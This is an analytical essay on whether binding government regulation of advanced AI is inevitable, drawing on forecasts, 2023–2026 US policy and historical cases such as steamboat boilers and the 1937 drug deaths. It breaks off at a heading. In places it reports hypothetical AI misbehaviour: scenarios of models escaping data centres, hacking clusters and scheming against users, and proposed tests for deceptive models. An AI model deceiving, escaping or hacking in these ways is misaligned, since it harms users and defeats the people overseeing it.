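# Will binding governance of advanced AI become unavoidable? The arguments for and against

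## What it means to say that AI governance is inevitable

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, institutions and customs that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), includes norms and processes as well as statutes. By this broad definition, governance already exists, since every AI company has some policy about what it will release. The dispute over inevitability is about the narrower category of binding governance, meaning rules on AI that a public authority can enforce with penalties, orders or bans.

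Many people who study or build the most advanced AI systems expect governments to eventually impose binding rules, whether or not anyone campaigns for them. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI oversight organisation Fathom, make the broader claim that "every frontier technology has eventually demanded governance" of a kind that neither markets nor government could supply alone. Their claim doesn't specify when AI would be governed, or who would govern whom.

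### The basic terms

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that no authority can enforce as law. The leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) made one on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with President Donald Trump on audits and internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

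Connor Martin is a former deputy director of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he argues that the accord falls short of this standard because its signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can prove a breach of that. On 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, so a company that misses that deadline would not break the law.

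Binding rules can take the form of advance regulation, which requires precautions before any harm occurs, as a building code does, or liability, which is the legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Ordinary negligence law already covers AI companies, and Hadfield and Freedman note that plaintiffs are suing developers over chatbots' part in cases of self-harm. Because general law of this kind existed before computers, the prediction that binding governance is inevitable is interesting only if it refers to rules made for AI.

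A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of frontier models changes every few months, and a government that wants to regulate them has to decide which models count. The June 2026 US executive order on frontier models does this with classified tests of hacking ability, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

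Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before releasing a model, or before building it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system for advanced models. Hadfield and Freedman use the term for a scheme in which the state licenses the private bodies that test the models.

### Five claims in one word

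The word "inevitable" runs together at least five claims.

1. Some binding law on AI will exist somewhere.
2. Every leading AI country will bind the developers of the strongest models.
3. The rules will change what developers do.
4. The rules will come before the worst harm.
5. The rules will bind across borders.

A speaker can prove the first and seem to have proved all five.

Binding law on AI already exists. The European Union's AI Act, which LawAI calls "the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI", has provisions on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Only repeal, in Europe and everywhere else with such a law, could now count against the claim that binding AI law will exist somewhere. The claim is therefore safe but not very informative, because a European statute is weak evidence about what the United States or China will do next.

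Whether every leading AI country will bind its strongest developers depends partly on which countries count as leading. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, observes with some alarm that China's government can veto the AI products its citizens use. Such a veto is a large part of binding a developer, though it does not necessarily cover models that a laboratory trains but does not release. In Britain, a government came to office in 2024 promising to regulate the development of frontier models as well as their use, but it had not done so a year later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

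The United States is the hardest case for the claim that AI governance is inevitable. Duball reports that it has no federal statute on frontier development and that Trump opposes one. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills in early December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

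The administration has intervened with companies one at a time, in what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that by mid-October it had still not published its framework for reviewing models. An order to one company may be enforceable and still hardly be a rule, because other companies cannot read it and know what to do.

Individual states have gone further, and California's SB 53 already binds large frontier developers. So the claim about leading countries holds in part of the United States but not at the federal level. The claim would fail if, by a date fixed in advance, either the United States or China still had no enforceable national rule on the companies that train the strongest models. It would fail more clearly if Congress passed a law overriding state AI laws (preemption) without replacing them.

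A law can also be in force without changing what companies do. Martin thinks companies will shift money, staff and computing power towards safety only if violations cost them more than racing ahead does. If a developer delayed a release or added a test because of a rule, that would be good evidence that the rule works. Unchanged budgets, tests and release dates would be evidence that it doesn't, as would companies treating fines as a running cost. Most laws on frontier models are very new, and whether they change companies' conduct is still an open question.

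Companies can also change their behaviour without any law, so such a change does not prove that a binding rule exists. In June 2026 OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. The company added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

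Nobody can confirm that rules will come before the worst harm while AI development continues, because nobody knows which harm will be the worst. A catastrophe with no rule in force would refute the claim immediately. Passing a law is not enough, because its measures may take effect much later. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, to be the strongest of the three bills. Its emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

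A government can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell in its market, as the EU does in its AI Act. But there is no rule on frontier models that binds both the United States and China and can be enforced on each. It would count against the larger claim, that binding governance across borders is inevitable, if no such rule existed by a stated date, or if a developer escaped a national rule by moving its training abroad and carried on as before.

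### Why "some day" is a weak claim

Suppose that a country has a steady 10% chance of passing a law each year. The chance that it passes none in n years is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 27% within 3 years, 65% within 10 and 88% within 20. Two forecasters who agree on the yearly odds can therefore seem to disagree if one says a law will probably not pass by the end of 2029 and the other says one will almost certainly pass eventually.

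Even a low yearly chance of a binding law makes one likely over a long enough period. At a steady 2% a year, the chance of a law is 6% within 3 years and 87% within a century. A prediction that a law will pass "some day" is compatible with nearly any steady chance above zero, so it gives little information about a technology that changes in months.

We can't assume that the chance of passing a law stays the same each year. If it starts at 10% and then halves every year, it never reaches zero, but the chance that a law ever passes is only about 19%. Political interest may well fade like this after a scandal. Hadfield and Freedman describe one way this could happen, in which self-regulation dampens support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability without the substance. Binding governance is therefore inevitable only if something keeps renewing the political pressure for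 it.

The odds are worse for the claim about the worst harm, because the law has to come before the catastrophe. Suppose the law keeps its steady 10% chance each year and a catastrophe has an independent 5% chance each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The catastrophe then comes in an earlier year than the law about 31% of the time, even though the law taken alone is all but certain in the long run.

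### Will, should, and how sure

"Demanded", in Hadfield and Freedman's sentence, can mean that earlier technologies needed governance, which is a judgment about what should have happened, or that they got it, which is a claim about the past that historians can check. Maas's review makes a similar distinction by separating research that clarifies the problem from proposals for policy. Martin separates the question of whether the companies should slow the training of their best models from the similar-looking question of whether they will.

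Whether people expect binding AI governance does not determine whether they want it. The James Madison Institute thinks the United States could slide into licensing quickly and opposes it, because a government that controls whether a company can earn revenue can extract concessions from it. Hadfield and Freedman want public rules and warn that they become harder to build the longer people wait. Their warning makes sense only if good rules, at least, are not inevitable.

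"Inevitable" is a stronger forecast than "likely". Taken strictly, it means that binding rules will come under every realistic course of events, so one plausible course without them refutes it. People still have to write and pass the laws, so even the strict version must mean that events will keep leading people to do so. "Likely" means that binding rules have better than even odds by some date, and a single country's failure to legislate does not refute that.

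"Likely unless something stops it" is a conditional forecast, and it is only about as informative as its list of obstacles. For a federal law in the United States, that list would have to include the president's opposition and the state of Congress. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus there as "elusive" in September. The conditional version is easier to defend than the strict one, but anyone who holds it needs to explain why the obstacles will be overcome.

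### Three hard cases for "binding"

Whether governance is binding depends on what a public authority can do to a company that refuses to comply. This is hard to judge for some arrangements.

A voluntary review is not binding governance, even if firms dare not refuse it, because refusal breaks no law. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before wider release. It disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) stresses, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". An enforceable order to withdraw a product would be binding. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes one such case, the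 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

A law that only requires a company to publish its own safety plan is binding, because an authority can penalise a company that publishes nothing. It is more binding if the authority can also penalise a company for departing from its plan, as California can under SB 53. The company still decides how demanding the plan is, so such a law is better evidence that governments will impose binding rules on developers than that those rules will change what developers do.

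A condition in a government contract is enforceable too, but the state enforces it as a customer, and a company can avoid it by selling to someone else. It therefore falls outside the definition, even though losing the government's business would cost many AI developers money. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of them. The same condition would be binding governance if a statute attached it to every sale of a frontier model, whether the buyer was public or private.

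## The argument that governance will come, premise by premise

People who expect binding rules on AI usually think political pressure for them will continue because each generation of models is more capable than the last, which gives voters and officials new reasons to worry. The argument has five premises.

1. AI's power and harms become visible gradually, over years.
2. Visible danger makes people demand rules.
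3. Courts, insurers and some AI companies push the same way.
4. Governments turn the demand into law.
5. Governments are able to enforce that law.

Pressure from courts, insurers and companies helps, but a legislature can act without it. The other four premises are all necessary. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. At 80% each, it would be 41%. In practice the premises support one another, because an alarmed public makes legislators more willing both to pass a law and to fund its enforcement, so the joint chance is higher than if they were independent. Even so, finding every premise plausible does not justify calling the conclusion inevitable.

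The five versions of the inevitability claim depend on different parts of the argument.

| Claim | Premises it depends on | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Some binding law on AI will exist somewhere | Visible danger, demand and legislation in one country | Nothing, since such law already exists |
| Every leading AI country will bind its strongest developers | Visible danger and legislation in each country, with either public demand or officials' own fears behind them | No leading country holds out for an advantage |
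| The rules will change what developers do | Legislation and enforcement | The rules ask for more than developers do already |
| The rules will come before the worst harm | Visible danger, demand, legislation and enforcement | Each step happens fast enough |
| The rules will bind across borders | The same four, in every country with frontier developers | Rival governments agree and can check on each other |

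The claim about timing depends most on gradual visibility. A build-up of 15 years and one of 15 months are both gradual, but few legislatures could keep up with the shorter one.

### Barnett's case against an "inattentive humanity"

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for most of these premises in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023). He argued against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will overlook the dangers of AI and pass no substantial safety rules unless a small group of worried researchers pushes it to act. Many in that group belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded a lot of AI safety work.

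Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain called an international summit, Congress held hearings, and prominent scientists signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. Barnett inferred from the timing that impressive new language models had prompted the response, rather than any special push by effective altruists. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as the models improved.

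He gave three reasons to think that governments would deal with even a technical problem, such as AI models that deceive their developers. People think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. AI capabilities will increase noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI. These reasons support the premises about visibility and demand, and to some extent the premise about legislation, but they don't address enforcement.

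Barnett put the chance at 60–90% that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety regulations that "include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models". His examples of such requirements were:

- testing a model rigorously in a simulation;
- modifying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it acts as if drunk, and then interrogating it;
- asking a separate "lie detector" model about it;
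- looking for hidden motives in its internal workings;
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that one is honest and exposes the others.

He did not claim that any of these was foolproof. If transformative AI arrived before 2035, he put the chance higher, at 75–94%.

Barnett predicted that rules would come, but he did not assume they would be good. He pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the copying itself infringed nobody's rights. He therefore urged effective altruists to work on the quality of AI rules and was sceptical of broad public campaigns for regulation. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed views that made him less likely to support heavy regulation of AI.

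### What his readers disputed

Ulrik Horn, commenting on the essay, suggested that policy was moving partly because effective altruists had paid for the work behind it. Horn noted that one ranking of think tanks on AI placed two institutes close to the movement above Chatham House, which is much older. Siebe Rozendal doubted the ranking but agreed that this work had made it easier for eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton to read the arguments and voice their concerns.

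This objection matters a great deal for the prediction that rules will come whether or not anyone campaigns for them. Another critic pointed out that Barnett's forecast could not test what would happen without campaigners. Barnett replied that predicting this had little value because campaigners would almost certainly intervene. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but it means his forecast could come true without showing that campaigning was unnecessary.

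Harrison Durland asked how often a lot of political talk leads to real action soon afterwards. He worried that governments would delay and dilute their measures, or divert them to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. The record in Congress gives his worry some support. *Congress Looks at a Roadmap for AI* (Werner, 2023) follows two AI bills introduced that year, one on deceptive election material and one on legal immunity, and neither became law.

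Barnett answered such doubts by arguing that governments had written the policies of 2023 when AI barely affected the world. His claim was about the trajectory of policy, and he expected policymakers to adjust the strictness of rules as evidence came in. This is a fair reply, but it makes his view hard to refute early on, since he would expect weak rules while AI is weak. Weak rules when AI is plainly powerful would count against his view.

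Greg Colbourn agreed that more was needed but doubted that ordinary regulation would be enough. He was worried that a moratorium was not under consideration at the British summit, and he argued that people were tolerating a risk of catastrophe from AI at least a thousand times higher than they accept from nuclear power. Barnett had written that he saw no strong evidence that an indefinite worldwide pause was necessary, while Colbourn saw no strong evidence that it was unnecessary. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is, but both could be right that some kind of rules are coming.

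The commenter SammyDMartin thought events had already vindicated Barnett, because Britain's new AI Safety Institute had announced that it would develop tests for models that deceive their operators. The announcement shows a government paying attention before any disaster, but the tests would become binding only if a law required developers to use them.

### Smoke without an alarm

Visible danger might not produce demand for governance if people all wait for each other to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

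Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He argued that fear of looking foolish holds people back more than doubt about the fire does. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

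He argued that no event would do this for AGI, and that although there may be warning signs, people will always be able to argue about what they mean. In the passage that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted, he concluded that people who wait for agreement will at best act too late to help much.

Barnett thought this thesis belonged to a wider picture in which AI has no large visible effects until the very end. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. Barnett pointed out that AI has instead developed inside large companies that sell it to the public. But his point answers only part of the 2017 essay, which allows for many warning signs and denies only that people will agree about them. Later milestones fit the essay quite well. People once proposed chess, Go and the Turing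 test as signs that AGI was near, and according to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI passed all of them without most people concluding that it was.

The essay also weakens Barnett's appeal to expert advice. Yudkowsky recalled that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. A government that listened to the best experts could have been misinformed until quite late.

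But legislators can act on hacking, fraud or harm to children without agreeing that AGI is near, and Biden acted in 2023 while experts were still arguing. The "no fire alarm" thesis is therefore a weak objection to the claim that binding rules will exist, but a much better one to the claim that they will come before the worst harm, because rules written for dangers everyone accepts may leave out the one people still dispute.

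### Disasters that people forget

In *The next decades might be wild* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a different failure, in which AI causes obvious disasters and little follows from them. Someone uses a model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to found a cult that would free it, then tries to escape its data centre. A medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit strangers for an experiment. Each story fades from the news as quickly as an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

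In Hobbhahn's scenario, the danger is visible and many people demand better regulation, but officials never pass any foundational law because they are understaffed and spend their time on scams, lawsuits and privacy disputes. AI companies have good political connections and can move their headquarters to whichever country offers them the most. Long-term risks rarely reach the agenda because voters have more pressing complaints about AI.

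Stefan Schubert, a philosopher, replied that oil spills are a poor comparison because people understand them, and one spill does not usually make people expect many more. He argued that harm from a new, poorly understood technology that gets much more powerful every year would frighten them more. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened this reply, since governments had reacted to AI before it did much damage.

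Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off revolution, and the Y2K computer bug. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that people confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

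But Schubert also listed conditions under which societies do sleepwalk into disaster:

- the disaster arrives too fast;
- people can't easily see whether it is coming;
- voters care more about other things;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
- the problem is technically harder than it looked.

Any of these could apply to AI, and he named AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. He added that optimistic predictions, like pessimistic ones, can be self-defeating. If enough people believe that governance is inevitable, fewer will work for it.

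Even if people remember a visible danger, governments may not act on it. In another scenario, *Catastrophe through Chaos*, the public dislikes learning that AI systems regularly scheme against their users, but governments take no major action because the systems are so useful. Developers shrug it off, saying the models are "really good at coding". This seems a more serious problem for the argument than forgetting, because AI becomes more valuable as well as more frightening as it grows more capable.

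### Backlash and takeover

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on fear of catastrophe. It describes a recurring cycle. Promoters advertise the benefits of a new technology, as they did with cars, television and the internet. Problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with new rules. When the commentary appeared, Congress was considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, so it was predicting a reversal.

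Critics of technology law see much the same cycle. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a sequence of "wonder, then fear, then legislation" and argues that the resulting laws protect established companies and suppress experiments. People who like the outcome and people who dislike it both describe the cycle, which is some evidence that it is real. However, both groups may be drawing on well-remembered cases and overlooking technologies that nobody regulated.

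The harms Brookings lists are mostly privacy intrusions, biased algorithms, false output and data breaches. A backlash against these could produce many AI laws without any rules for frontier models. The laws could also come slowly. Miessler (2026), in *An Unemotional Analysis of This AI Regulation Situation*, considers AI regulation entirely predictable, but notes that policy on weapons, drugs and heavy machinery took decades or centuries.

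Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much faster change in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected the American national security establishment to take over the most important AI work, and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a private startup could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies or command it responsibly, and that officials would see this once the models became powerful enough. He thought the arrangement might look more like the government's relationship with defence contractors than outright nationalisation.

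This route does not depend on public demand, so it could work where voters care little about AI. But a state that runs a frontier project controls it as an owner or a customer, and may exempt it from the rules that apply to everyone else. Aschenbrenner's prediction could therefore come true while binding governance stayed weak.

### How the predictions have fared

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, little more than a year after Barnett had cited it as a clear sign that society would take AI seriously. The order had required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about its plans, its security measures and who owned the model's weights, according to the terms of *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

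The revocation shows that governments can remove rules while AI is getting more powerful, so attention to AI does not always push policy in the same direction. It does not refute Barnett, who forecast rules by 2035. In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* recounts.

Soon after the revocation, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that Trump would restore parts of the order. The prediction was half right, because the June 2026 executive order brought back early government access to new models, but only by invitation.

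Barnett's forecast has eight years left. If the chance of such a rule were the same every year, his 60–90% would imply roughly 8–19% a year, and a 53–78% chance of no rule by now. The lack of a federal rule on deception so far is therefore weak evidence against his forecast. A state law could also satisfy his wording, though California's SB 53 lets developers decide how demanding their own safety plans are.

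Hobbhahn describes officials who deal with one problem after another and pass no foundational law. This fits the US federal government reasonably well, but not the European Union or California. No disaster like the virus he describes has happened yet, so we don't know whether people would forget one. Brookings was right that political interest would grow, as the AI bills moving through House committees in 2026 show, but Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

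Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true by the end of 2028. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). The federal government has since ordered Anthropic to restrict particular models, which is far short of running the company.

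### What forecasters expect

The most popular forecasting question on American AI law, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, covers only 2026. In July 2026, its 820 forecasters put the probability at 21%, and Metaculus listed a watered-down executive order among the reasons for doubt. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question had put it at 26% in May.

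Under the terms, a federal law or executive order must place a new safety requirement on some private developer or deployer of AI, and it must take effect during 2026. The requirement must aim to prevent material harm from a model's general abilities or its misuse. Compulsory risk assessments, incident reports and limits on access would all qualify. The requirement must also apply because of the model's general capability, so a rule about one use or one audience doesn't count, and neither do rules on privacy, copyright or government purchasing. The companies' accord with Trump doesn't meet these terms because it is neither a law nor an executive order.

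Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) has narrower terms. It requires a new statute or final agency rule that makes testing, vetting or licensing compulsory for models about as good at hacking or biology as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Executive orders, proposed rules, state laws and orders to single companies don't count. The price was 35% in June 2026, higher than on the Metaculus question, even though any statute that met these terms would very probably meet Metaculus's looser ones too. The market had only seven traders, so the price is probably wrong. One automated trader put the chance at 15–18%, on the grounds that an agency would already need to have a rule out for public comment.

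Over a slightly longer period the odds have risen. In November 2025, a related Metaculus question, *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025), showed a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. By June 2026, Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems* showed 35%. The chance of a formal government veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 rose from 10% in Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) to 30%. By mid-2026, then, forecasters had become less sceptical of binding federal rules, but they still thought this presidency would probably end without them.

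A bargain over preemption could produce a federal law sooner. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* points out that Republicans who want to override state AI laws through the normal legislative process need several Democratic votes in the Senate. They would probably have to offer some substantive federal AI policy in return. LawAI thought that nothing would most likely come of it.

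Forecasts for 2035 depend heavily on who is forecasting and what counts. A Manifold market that closely matches Barnett's prediction stood at 82% in February 2026, according to a list on the page of another Manifold market, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which resolved to "no". Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance to compulsory evaluations for catastrophic risk by accredited bodies before 2035. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since a rule can include some method for detecting deception without sending every model to an accredited tester.

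## How earlier dangerous technologies came to be regulated, or did not

Predictions that governments will regulate AI often rest on history. The US Congress eventually passed safety laws after boilers exploded, medicines poisoned people and aircraft collided. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation now commonly say that new statutes follow "crises", "tragedies" or "scandals". But Congress has also left some dangerous products unregulated and protected the makers of others from lawsuits.

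| Technology | Harm | What Congress did | Years between | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | First deadly explosion, 1816 | Required boiler inspections, 1838 | 22 | Explosion of the *Moselle*, 1838 | No measurable effect until a stricter act in 1852 |
| Medicines | An untested drug killed 105 people, 1937 | Required proof of safety before sale, 1938 | 1 | The same deaths | Helped to spare the US the thalidomide disaster |
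| Aviation | A midair collision killed 128 people, 1956 | Created an independent safety agency, 1958 | 2 | That collision and two more in 1958 | Flying became safer, partly through better technology |
| Civil nuclear power | None before the law | Banned private use, 1946; allowed it under a regulator, 1954 | Law came first | Military secrecy | The regulator also had to promote the industry |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Passed no law | No harm and no law | Scientists' own warnings | Laboratories followed funding guidelines |
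| Internet platforms | No clear starting date | Shielded platforms from liability for users' posts, 1996 | Not applicable | Growth of the internet | Few federal duties since |
| Dietary supplements | Illnesses from L-tryptophan, 1989 | Let makers sell without approval, 1994 | 5 | Lobbying by makers and users | Regulators must show that a product is unsafe |
| Gun makers | No clear starting date | Blocked most lawsuits over crimes committed with guns, 2005 | Not applicable | Lawsuits by American cities | The shield is still in force |
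| Flaws in consumer software | First major internet worm, 1988 | Passed no general security law | 38 so far | Nothing yet | The EU passed such a law in 2024 |

The short gaps for medicines and aviation are misleading because both are measured from a point after federal regulation had begun. *History of Federal Regulation* lists federal drug laws from 1902 and 1906. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dates the first federal air safety law to 1926, when fatal accidents were routine and the industry asked for rules. The acts of 1938 and 1958 therefore strengthened existing systems. Congress has no comparable AI regulator to strengthen, so steamboats, which had no federal safety law before 1838, may be the better guide to how long a first law takes.

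### Why some disasters lead to laws

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the political agenda. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea to the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policymaking as several streams that usually run separately. In Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the problem stream is the recognition that policymakers need to deal with something, the policy stream is the development of workable proposals, and the politics stream includes elections, lobbying and changes in public mood. A disaster can change the problem and politics streams in a day, but developing a workable proposal usually takes years.

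Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over who should clean up spills and how. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Woodslane, the book's Australian distributor, attributes the difference to the visibility of the oil and the existing polarisation of nuclear politics. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the debate, but that interest groups often try to contain an issue afterwards as well as to expand it.

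So a disaster is more likely to produce a law if somebody has a proposal ready, people can identify who was responsible, and an organised group is willing to fight for the law. All three conditions held after the 1937 drug deaths.

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. S.E. Massengill, a firm in Tennessee, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The firm tested only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the rest. They could legally seize it only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none,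 according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The FDA could not have seized it if the firm had called it a "solution".

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, and consumer groups and journalists had campaigned for it. Ballentine adds that its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937. One company caused the deaths, and its owner said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part". President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first reports of deaths. The disaster also led Congress to strengthen the bill by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. These accounts come from the FDA, which had wanted the law and gained power from it, but the dates support them. In 1962 another pending drug bill passed after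 thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe.

The steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, but the disaster did not lead to a law. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi calculate in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that 1830 was by far the most dangerous year for boiler explosions between 1825 and 1860. Congress responded by paying for research, and a safety bill failed in 1832.

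Nobody then had a good proposal, because nobody knew why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water inside the boilers split into hydrogen and oxygen. People blamed reckless captains and badly trained engineers rather than any one company, and many boats had five or more owners. Opponents of the bill appealed to the constitutional protection of property. Travellers were most at risk, but they were probably too scattered to lobby as a group.

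When the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, government-funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had finished their experiments and the Senate had already passed a bill. The House passed it after the explosion. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, but the number may be higher, since *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology reports more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors.

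The existence of a bill explains why Congress acted in 1838 at least as well as the danger of steamboat travel does. The *Moselle* explosion of 1838 was a bigger disaster than the *Helen McGregor* explosion of 1830, but per mile travelled, explosions killed fewer than half as many people in 1838 as in 1830 (0.47 deaths per million person-miles, down from 1.15).

Several AI bills are already before Congress, and only a few companies train the strongest models, so a disaster clearly caused by one of those models would be more like the 1937 case than the 1830 one. Responsibility would be harder to assign for a disaster with many causes, such as a cyberattack that used several models and an old flaw in someone else's software.

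### The first law was a weak one

The 1838 steamboat act was the first federal safety regulation in the United States, and it did very little. It required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but did not specify what to look for. An inspector's only pay for the job was $5 per visit from the boat's owner. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues tested for an effect on explosions and found none.

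The 1852 act was much more demanding. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could reveal weaknesses invisible to the eye. The government paid the inspectors, who could also order repairs at any time and license engineers and pilots. Based on figures from Langlois and colleagues, the rate of explosions from 1853 to 1860 averaged about 63% below the earlier trend, though the gap had narrowed to about 42% by 1860.

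The law was only part of the reason boats became safer. Explosions per mile had already fallen by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, as builders improved their designs and crews gained experience. Better pumps, which kept water in the boiler while a boat was at the dock, came into wide use just before the second act. Langlois and colleagues think federal research on boilers may have mattered more in the long run than federal rules.

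Congress passed the stronger steamboat law in 1852 only after another run of deaths, though the number of deaths is doubtful. *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives more than 700 from seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the law. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply only about 390 deaths from explosions in all of 1851 and 1852 on the western rivers, where most of these boats ran. The figure of 700 is too high unless many of the deaths happened elsewhere.

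Aviation also needed several rounds of legislation. A 1931 crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne led to public calls for more federal oversight, and a senator died in another crash four years later. Congress created a new authority in 1938. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, Congress took more than two years to create an independent agency, even though a presidential adviser had recommended one in May 1957. *Air Law* gives much of the credit for the agency's creation to two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958.

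### Governing without a disaster

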